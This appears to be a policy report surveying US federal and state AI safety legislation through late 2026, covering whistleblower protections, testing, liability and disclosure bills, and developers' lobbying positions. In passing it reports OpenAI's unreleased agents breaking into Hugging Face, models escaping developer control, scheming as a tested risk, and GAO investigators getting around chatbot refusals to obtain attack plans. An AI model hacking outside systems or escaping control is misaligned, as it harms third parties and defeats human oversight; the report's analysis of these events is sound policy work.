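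The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Depending on its wording, such a promise could extend to conversations with outside safety groups, which the Act does not cover. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November.

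Constantin's article also describes a second group of employees, whom the Act would serve better. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Warnings to executives are internal reports, so the Act would protect the two employees if they reasonably believed that the poor monitoring left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed. The breach made that belief much easier to defend, but the employees would have needed to defend it before the breach.

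The two cases show why Saunders's demands belong together. Outside safety groups have the technical expertise he wanted in a contact, but employees who talk to them would have no protection. Employees would be protected if they went to a member of Congress, who may not understand the problem. Until the government has an office with the necessary expertise, some staff will probably keep turning to people like Greenblatt.

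Another dismissal shows how hard retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who, a few weeks earlier, had opposed the launch of a product as risky and warned about the safety of children. OpenAI said that her warnings played no part in the dismissal. It accused her of sex discrimination against a man on its staff, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If her concerns met the bill's definitions, the airline rules would require OpenAI to produce convincing evidence of its reason for firing her.

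### California's narrower protection

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, already protects some AI whistleblowers, but it covers fewer people and fewer dangers than Grassley's bill.

| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed | In force since January 2026 |
| People | Employees and contractors, current and former, of nearly any business | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
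| Danger | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Breach of law | Any federal law, if connected with AI | SB 53 itself |
| Outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress | California's attorney general, federal authorities |

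Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Under the limit on jobs, Saunders might have qualified because he researched how to control advanced AI. He said hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4, but most of them would not have qualified because safety was not their job. Even Saunders would have had to connect the theft of a 2023 model to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

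Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and to update them each month on the status of their reports. This is close to part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. Other employees in California can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers illegal acts, so they still face the gap Toner described.

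### Proposals to widen the bill

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far but argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They want Congress to borrow more from other whistleblower laws, with finance as the model. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the SEC later wrote rules against the methods companies used to buy silence.

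The SEC can punish a company for using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting to the agency, even if the company has not retaliated against anyone. Grassley's bill has no equivalent provision. Under the bill, an employee has to suffer retaliation and then complain, so a company could keep an intimidating agreement in its contracts at little risk. Many employees would never learn that they could ignore it. Mitchell suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff, which would help, but the bill does not include this.

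The SEC also pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties, but the Act offers none, as Legal 500 notes. The SEC's system would be hard to copy for AI safety because its rewards are a share of the penalties it collects, and a company that ignores a danger without breaking a law pays no penalty.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the "lawful act" it protects includes copying confidential files to support a report. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential documents when it dismissed her, and a company facing a claim under the Act could make the same accusation. Existing federal law allows people to disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could be sued over trade secrets. Companies have a reasonable interest in secrecy, since a careless disclosure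 could help a rival or a foreign government build the same model. Congress could address both concerns by allowing confidential disclosure to named officials.

No major developer appears to have publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI's defence of the firings suggests that a company's objections would focus on its right to control sensitive information.

### Eighteen months without a vote

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar had questioned the witnesses in 2024. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, led a companion bill in the House.

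Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which handles employment law, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it himself. In June 2025, the National Whistleblower Center and 21 other groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, supporting the bill. A year after the bill's introduction, BillTrack50 listed no action since the referral.

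Grassley then tried two ways around the committee. In June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

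No published account appears to name the senator who objected to Grassley's bill or give the reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was probably John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, which Rand Paul stopped on 16 September (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into prescription software. The other may have been Grassley's, in which case the objection came from his own party.

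Paul's argument applies only partly to Grassley's bill, which does not require anyone to change a product. But the bill's definitions are also broad, and a senator who dislikes wide mandates could object that it gives workers in every industry that uses AI a new right to sue. Limiting the bill to AI developers would address that objection but would exclude people such as the hospital nurse.

The House had its own version of these protections in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft was later split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

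Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the bill. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive. Grassley's own bill expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027, so a supporter would have to reintroduce it. Four of its seven sponsors are Democrats, and their party will then control both chambers and can give the bill the committee vote it never had.

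## Bills and laws on testing, liability and disclosure

By early December 2026 Congress had also passed none of the measures on testing, liability and disclosure that the 2024 witnesses requested, although members of both parties had written bills on all three. California and New York passed laws, but these mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices and leave the testing to them.

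### From the framework to a testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023, a year before the hearing. Under the outline from Blumenthal's office, any company developing a sophisticated general-purpose model such as GPT-4, or a model for a high-risk use such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, it would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and failures. People harmed by an AI system could sue.

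Saunders told the subcommittee that an oversight organisation and mandatory transparency of the kind the framework proposed would be important steps. Harris said he hoped the senators' proposals would become law (Hendrix). The plan was already late by then, as Blumenthal had said at a hearing in September 2023 that he hoped for legislation by the end of that year (transcript in Miller, *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Neither senator appears to have introduced the whole framework as a bill, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

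Two parts of the framework went further in Congress. In 2023 the senators introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The framework also called for a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes of real people. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar addressed that subject in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025.

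On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to take part and hand over what the programme asked for, including code, training data and model weights. The department would test for dangers including loss of control, use of the model as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and scheming, which Saunders had described to the senators a year earlier. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

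| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
| Which models | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Models above 10^26 training operations |
| Condition for release | A licence | Taking part in the testing programme |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | Yes | No |
| Disclosure | To users, researchers and a public database | To the government |
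| Labels on AI-made deepfakes | Yes | No |
| Duration | No limit | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The bill also sets no standard that models must pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after alarming test results, because the department would not license models. The bill would mainly produce information, including a plan for permanent oversight that the department would send to Congress within a year. That is a reasonable first step if lawmakers doubt that anyone yet knows how to write a good safety standard, but it falls short of the third-party testing that Saunders had asked for.

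The threshold is a second problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of what the bill requires. The bill would therefore not have covered the model that Microsoft tried out in India and that Saunders said hundreds of employees could have stolen. A high threshold spares small companies, but developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations each year, so a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models. The Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill, does not appear to have voted on it.

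### Liability

On the same day, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a second bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured people could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous system. A company that used someone else's system would be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could pass stronger laws.

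This answers Toner's and Harris's requests on liability fairly directly, but the senators had a more immediate prompt. Two weeks before they introduced the bill, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide told Hawley's subcommittee on crime about their children's conversations with chatbots.

The bill suits such cases better than it suits the break-in at Hugging Face. Product liability law developed around products that companies have put on the market, and at least one of the models involved in that attack was unreleased. Two newer bills would address this gap by letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act.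 Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat also published a draft in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue their developers.

Congress has passed none of these bills. Every unpassed bill expires in January, so the AI LEAD Act will have to be reintroduced. It will also need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin did not seek re-election in 2026.

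### The Senate talks of 2026

The Senate's main negotiation began from an AI accountability act that John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. Thune has since become majority leader, and in 2026 he, Klobuchar and Cruz were revising the bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

The new version would put a duty of care on developers, requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the commerce secretary could demand proof of these precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products. Nobody had publicly settled what "reasonable" would mean. Toner had told the senators that developers should not release a model until it meets a definite standard, but a duty of care would leave that standard to the secretary and, later,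 to judges. Under such a law, OpenAI could have argued that one week of tests on GPT-4o was reasonable because its rivals were also in a hurry. However, a general duty would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also discussed letting the government block unsafe models. Companies could contest a block in federal court, but the senators had not agreed how much power the government would have. If officials needed a judge's permission first, they might have only days to prove their case before a launch. If the company had to sue after a block, the model would stay off the market while the court decided, and a mistaken block could do a good deal of damage to the business.

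The third element was preemption of state law. The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Republicans had wanted a similar measure for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

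On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the law should go, in which Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had made her concerns public. On 14 September, Trump said that the government already had adequate tools, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the committee could now consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate on 30 September.

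In October Cantwell published her own framework, which would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including losing control of an agent and the failure of a critical safeguard. Cruz said in November that he still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### The Frontier Act

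Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in the House on 23 July 2026, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require developers to assess the safety of their models, submit to independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the auditors.

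Toner had suggested this. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have licensed the developers themselves, giving the government far more control over who may build a model. Under the Frontier Act, an ordinary release would need no permission. The commerce secretary could intervene only by emergency order, after finding that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

Such an order could restrict development and internal use as well as release, so it could cover models that a company was still testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. But the secretary would probably have had trouble using the power in July, since nobody had reported any injury and OpenAI took several days to find out that its agents were responsible. To use the power, the secretary needs prompt incident reports and people in government who can understand them.

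By December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Letting stricter state laws stand may by itself lose the bill Republican votes, because much of what it offers industry is a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws.

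### After the midterms

Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If united, they could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most legislation. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so a testing law in 2027 probably requires either Trump's consent or that many Republicans voting against him.

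Owen Daniels, of the Georgetown centre where Toner works, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of these five requests matches what the witnesses asked for on testing, liability or disclosure.

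Democrats have not agreed on a plan of their own. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who wants firm requirements for third-party evaluation, proposed a select committee on AI, but several incoming chairs showed little enthusiasm. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee that has held the whistleblower bill, wants to go much further than the 2024 witnesses did. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The penalties might deter misconduct but could also silence some witnesses, because the employees who know most about a disabled safeguard may have helped to disable it.

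Maggie Hassan has the firmest plans. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and she had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to test whether chatbots would help a terrorist. When its investigators posed as attackers in spring 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced an attack plan in under 12 hours, two for bombing crowds and two for striking the electrical grid, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. One chatbot at first refused to explain how to build the bomb, but the investigators got around the refusal. Saunders had told the Senate in 2024 that anyone could still get around refusals in OpenAI's systems.

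The GAO wrote that the details were not novel and that many were available online. The chatbots cut weeks or months of planning to hours and sometimes raised ideas that basic research would have missed. The companies replied that they were still improving their safeguards, and some pointed to newer models. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan answered that the older models are still available.

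She plans to hold hearings with experts early in 2027, followed by a law that would bar companies from releasing a model until they had clearly put safeguards in place. She also wants companies to report people who try to misuse their models, and says Democrats mean to combine the work of several committees in one package. Her release rule would go further than both the Risk Evaluation Act and the Frontier Act because developers would bear the burden of proof before launch. It would also need to define adequate safeguards, since determined investigators got past those of all four companies.

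### California's veto and its second attempt

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, twelve days after the Senate hearing. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. The state attorney general could have sued developers who violated these requirements.

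Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and leading legislators in August 2024 to support California's SB 1047 after OpenAI opposed it. In early September, more than 100 current and former employees of the big developers signed a letter supporting the bill. Newsom objected that a rule based on models' size and cost would miss smaller models that might be equally dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security.

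After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they favoured disclosure, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and some outside verification. Wiener reshaped his next bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 omits the duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits that were in SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

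Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published safety rules now breaks the law. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2024 and had covered GPT-4o, the attorney general could have taken up complaints that OpenAI had not fully carried out its Preparedness Framework. The company could still have loosened its rules, provided that it published the change and its reasons. The law also lets companies make most of the smaller decisions that, as Toner had warned, determine what a written commitment means in practice.

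### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office is the closest thing so far to the oversight body that Saunders and Harris wanted, but it can't stop a release.

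Illinois legislators passed a transparency bill for the largest models in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the House's June 2026 draft of the federal bill could override three state laws on frontier developers, while leaving alone general laws and those on chatbot conversations. If Congress preempted the states without adopting duties at least as strong, the witnesses would lose most of what lawmakers have enacted.

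The New York City Council does not appear to have passed Speaker Julie Menin's AI bills by early December. A city can set conditions for the AI it buys and, within limits, for businesses that serve its residents, but it has no practical way to supervise how a company in San Francisco trains a model. The bills' main value to the insiders was therefore the hearing.

### Harris's deepfake bills

On 17 September 2024, the day Harris testified, Newsom signed the two election bills that Harris had helped to write. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made or altered election material in the months around a vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material.

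Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued at once. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230. Blumenthal and Hawley had tried to remove Section 230 protection for AI companies, but their bill might not have saved AB 2655, which applied to social networks.

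Harris's wider request, for marks of origin on AI-made content, was more successful. Two days after the hearing, Newsom signed SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to embed such marks and offer a free tool for detecting them. Legislators later postponed its start to August 2026. Laws that make a company describe its own product have so far faced fewer obstacles than laws about what people may post.

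### Where each request stood

| Request in 2024 | Nearest bill or law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | In force; in force from January 2027 |
| Research on testing and safety | Risk Evaluation Act | Not passed |
| Outside audits | Frontier Act | Not passed; authors divided |
| Whistleblower protection | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed |
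| Technical expertise in government | Frontier Act's under secretary for AI security | Not passed |
| Liability | AI LEAD Act | Not passed |
| Licensing and an oversight body | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Apparently never introduced as a whole |
| Marks of origin | California's SB 942 | Law |
| No exemption for open-weight models | SB 53, which makes none | In force |

The six companies whose chiefs signed Trump's accord in September 2026 have accepted outside auditors in principle, but the accord is voluntary.

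### Whether the testimony caused any of it

Judging by the dates, the testimony probably did not have a large effect on legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote their framework before the four witnesses spoke, and California's legislature had passed SB 1047 and Harris's bills before the hearing. The 2026 Senate talks had begun and stalled by the time Kokotajlo testified.

Sponsors have not claimed the connection either. When Blumenthal announced the Risk Evaluation Act, he complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing, which is close to what Saunders had said under oath. Neither he nor Hawley appears to have named Saunders or the other witnesses. Senators may adopt an argument without crediting its source, so this is weak evidence that the hearing had no influence, but nothing shows that it did.

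The influence of insiders who went to the press is easier to trace. Trahan, who co-wrote the Frontier Act, had cited their warnings in a 2024 letter to Altman that relied on a newspaper report. Reuters linked the alarm around the Senate talks partly to Coxon's resignation post, which he published on X almost a month before he testified anywhere. WLRN connected the rush of bills to an event, the Hugging Face attack. Harris directly influenced the text of two laws, but he did so as an adviser to the California legislators who wrote them.

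In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and found that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and whom they invite. This makes witnesses' influence hard to measure, because a chairman who already favours a law can choose witnesses who favour it too. Harris and Saunders praised the framework of the two senators who had invited them.

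Burstein and Hirsh (2007), in *Interest Organizations, Information, and Policy Innovation in the U.S. Congress*, tested the effect on legislation more directly. They coded what witnesses had said about a few dozen policy proposals and compared this with whether Congress enacted them. Congress was more likely to enact a proposal when witnesses offered evidence that it would work, though the study cannot rule out that good proposals attract good evidence. If the finding holds, the 2024 panel lacked the kind of evidence that helps bills pass. Its members had seen the problem from inside, but they had little evidence that licensing or audits would solve it, and few governments had tried either on AI.

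*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of chosen witnesses by using an experiment. The researchers offered randomly selected Brazilian mayors a briefing on evidence that reminder letters make people pay their taxes. The briefing raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points. But the letters were cheap and backed by solid evidence, and the mayors could adopt them on their own authority. A senator persuaded by Saunders would still have needed dozens of colleagues, the House and the president to pass a law.

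## What developers told lawmakers about regulation

At the September 2024 hearing, Senator Blumenthal complained that big technology companies tell Congress they are "in favor of regulation, just not that regulation", as Hendrix records. The leading AI developers had asked for regulation in general terms, as Altman did in 2023. Their responses to particular bills are a better guide to what they would accept, and the first important test of their position came a few weeks before the insiders testified.

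### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that Congress should handle many of the risks because they concern national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one.

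Kwon's first argument has some merit, because a state attorney general generally has no access to classified information about foreign weapons programmes and no laboratory to check whether a model's advice on making a weapon would work.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered their former employer on 22 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They pointed out that Altman had called for regulation before Congress but now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table". They said the federal proposals OpenAI preferred would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress could override California's law if it ever did act. OpenAI had also threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act, and had stayed. Leaving California would not have helped the company, because SB 1047 covered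 anyone doing business there.

Events have supported their view of Congress, which had still passed no such law by December 2026. Their claim that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required is weaker. The company had made similar voluntary commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit, but nobody could sue it for breaking those. A company can sincerely intend to test its models and still object to a court deciding whether it tested them well enough. Altman could also want a federal law and oppose a state one without strictly contradicting himself, so his later statements about federal rules are the better test of his sincerity.

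In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove from the bill a planned state agency and the penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. Legislators largely did so. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He also wrote that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

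Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for negotiating in good faith but disagreed with some of the changes it had won. Amodei's letter helped the bill less than a plain endorsement would have, but it offered much more support than OpenAI did. Anthropic's objection to penalties before any harm had occurred foreshadowed the dispute over its own bill two years later.

### Altman's testimony in 2025

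Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to the race for AI if America followed Europe and required heavy-handed government approval in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous. He also said he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules and wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

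Two years earlier, Altman had suggested a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Such a licence is a form of prior approval, so his position had changed considerably. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman might have distinguished between licensing a company and approving each of its models. But he does not seem to have renewed his licensing proposal or corrected the comparison with Europe, whose AI Act does not require government approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

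Altman acknowledged the change. Asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said some policy was good, but that he had grown more afraid of it going too far. He was now arguing against strong rules at the federal level too. People may reasonably change their minds in two years, but for the senators this shift weakened the 2023 testimony as evidence of what OpenAI would support, and it gave Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter more weight than it had when they wrote it.

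### From disclosure to mandatory rules

Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei proposed a national transparency standard instead, and noted that no federal law required the disclosures he said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were making voluntarily. That September the company endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt at an AI safety law. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them.

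By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for more than disclosure. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June. Anthropic's framework would require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and submit to independent evaluation. It would also let the government block dangerous releases. It would cover only companies that develop very large models and have AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

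On 9 September 2026, as senators pressed OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does". Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Capability-based rules set a developer's duties by what its model can do, whereas the Senate's Risk Evaluation Act and several state laws set them by the amount of computing used to train it. Capability-based rules address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. They are harder to apply, because a regulator can calculate the amount of computing before training starts but has to test a model to learn its capabilities.

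Lehane's call went well beyond Altman's 2025 position, though it did not revive the 2023 idea of licensing. OpenAI's conduct in Massachusetts suggests that its support for regulation had limits. In early September, the state's senate was considering a requirement that developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supported the measure, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Within a week, OpenAI was asking Congress to require independent assessments. It may have objected only to a state rule, or to the four-month interval. Still, it opposed a requirement that state legislators might soon adopt and supported one in Congress, where talks were about to stall.

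### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal safety bill, and published the bill's text. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Some of the draft is close to what the 2024 witnesses wanted. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Independent evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

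Critics objected mainly to the section on stopping a model. The government could stop one only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, which is over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal court in Washington, DC.

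Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a judge would decide every question in court "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the judge would have no such instruction about the harm of leaving the model running. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, added that the department would have to prove that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

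The critics' main comparison was with the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order without first going to a judge. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

| | Frontier Act, as introduced | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
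| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| New standards without a new law | Commerce can write them | Commerce has almost no power to write them |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | No new state duties | Overridden |
| Internal use of a model | An order can stop it | An order can stop it |

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said of Anthropic's leaked draft bill that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. But he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought it improved on the Frontier Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Bullock alongside harsher critics, including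 Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face attack and still think a bill from June was enough.

Had the draft been law during that attack in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the breach, since Anthropic says the draft requires a report when a model escapes and gains access to outside systems. Stopping the agents would have been much harder. The attack caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen. The Frontier Act also requires a catastrophe to be imminent, but it would have let the secretary act first and defend the decision later.

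### State laws and Anthropic's reply

In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only by passing a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft would have overridden the main parts of the California and New York laws on frontier AI, and of a similar one in Illinois, without clearly meeting that condition. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

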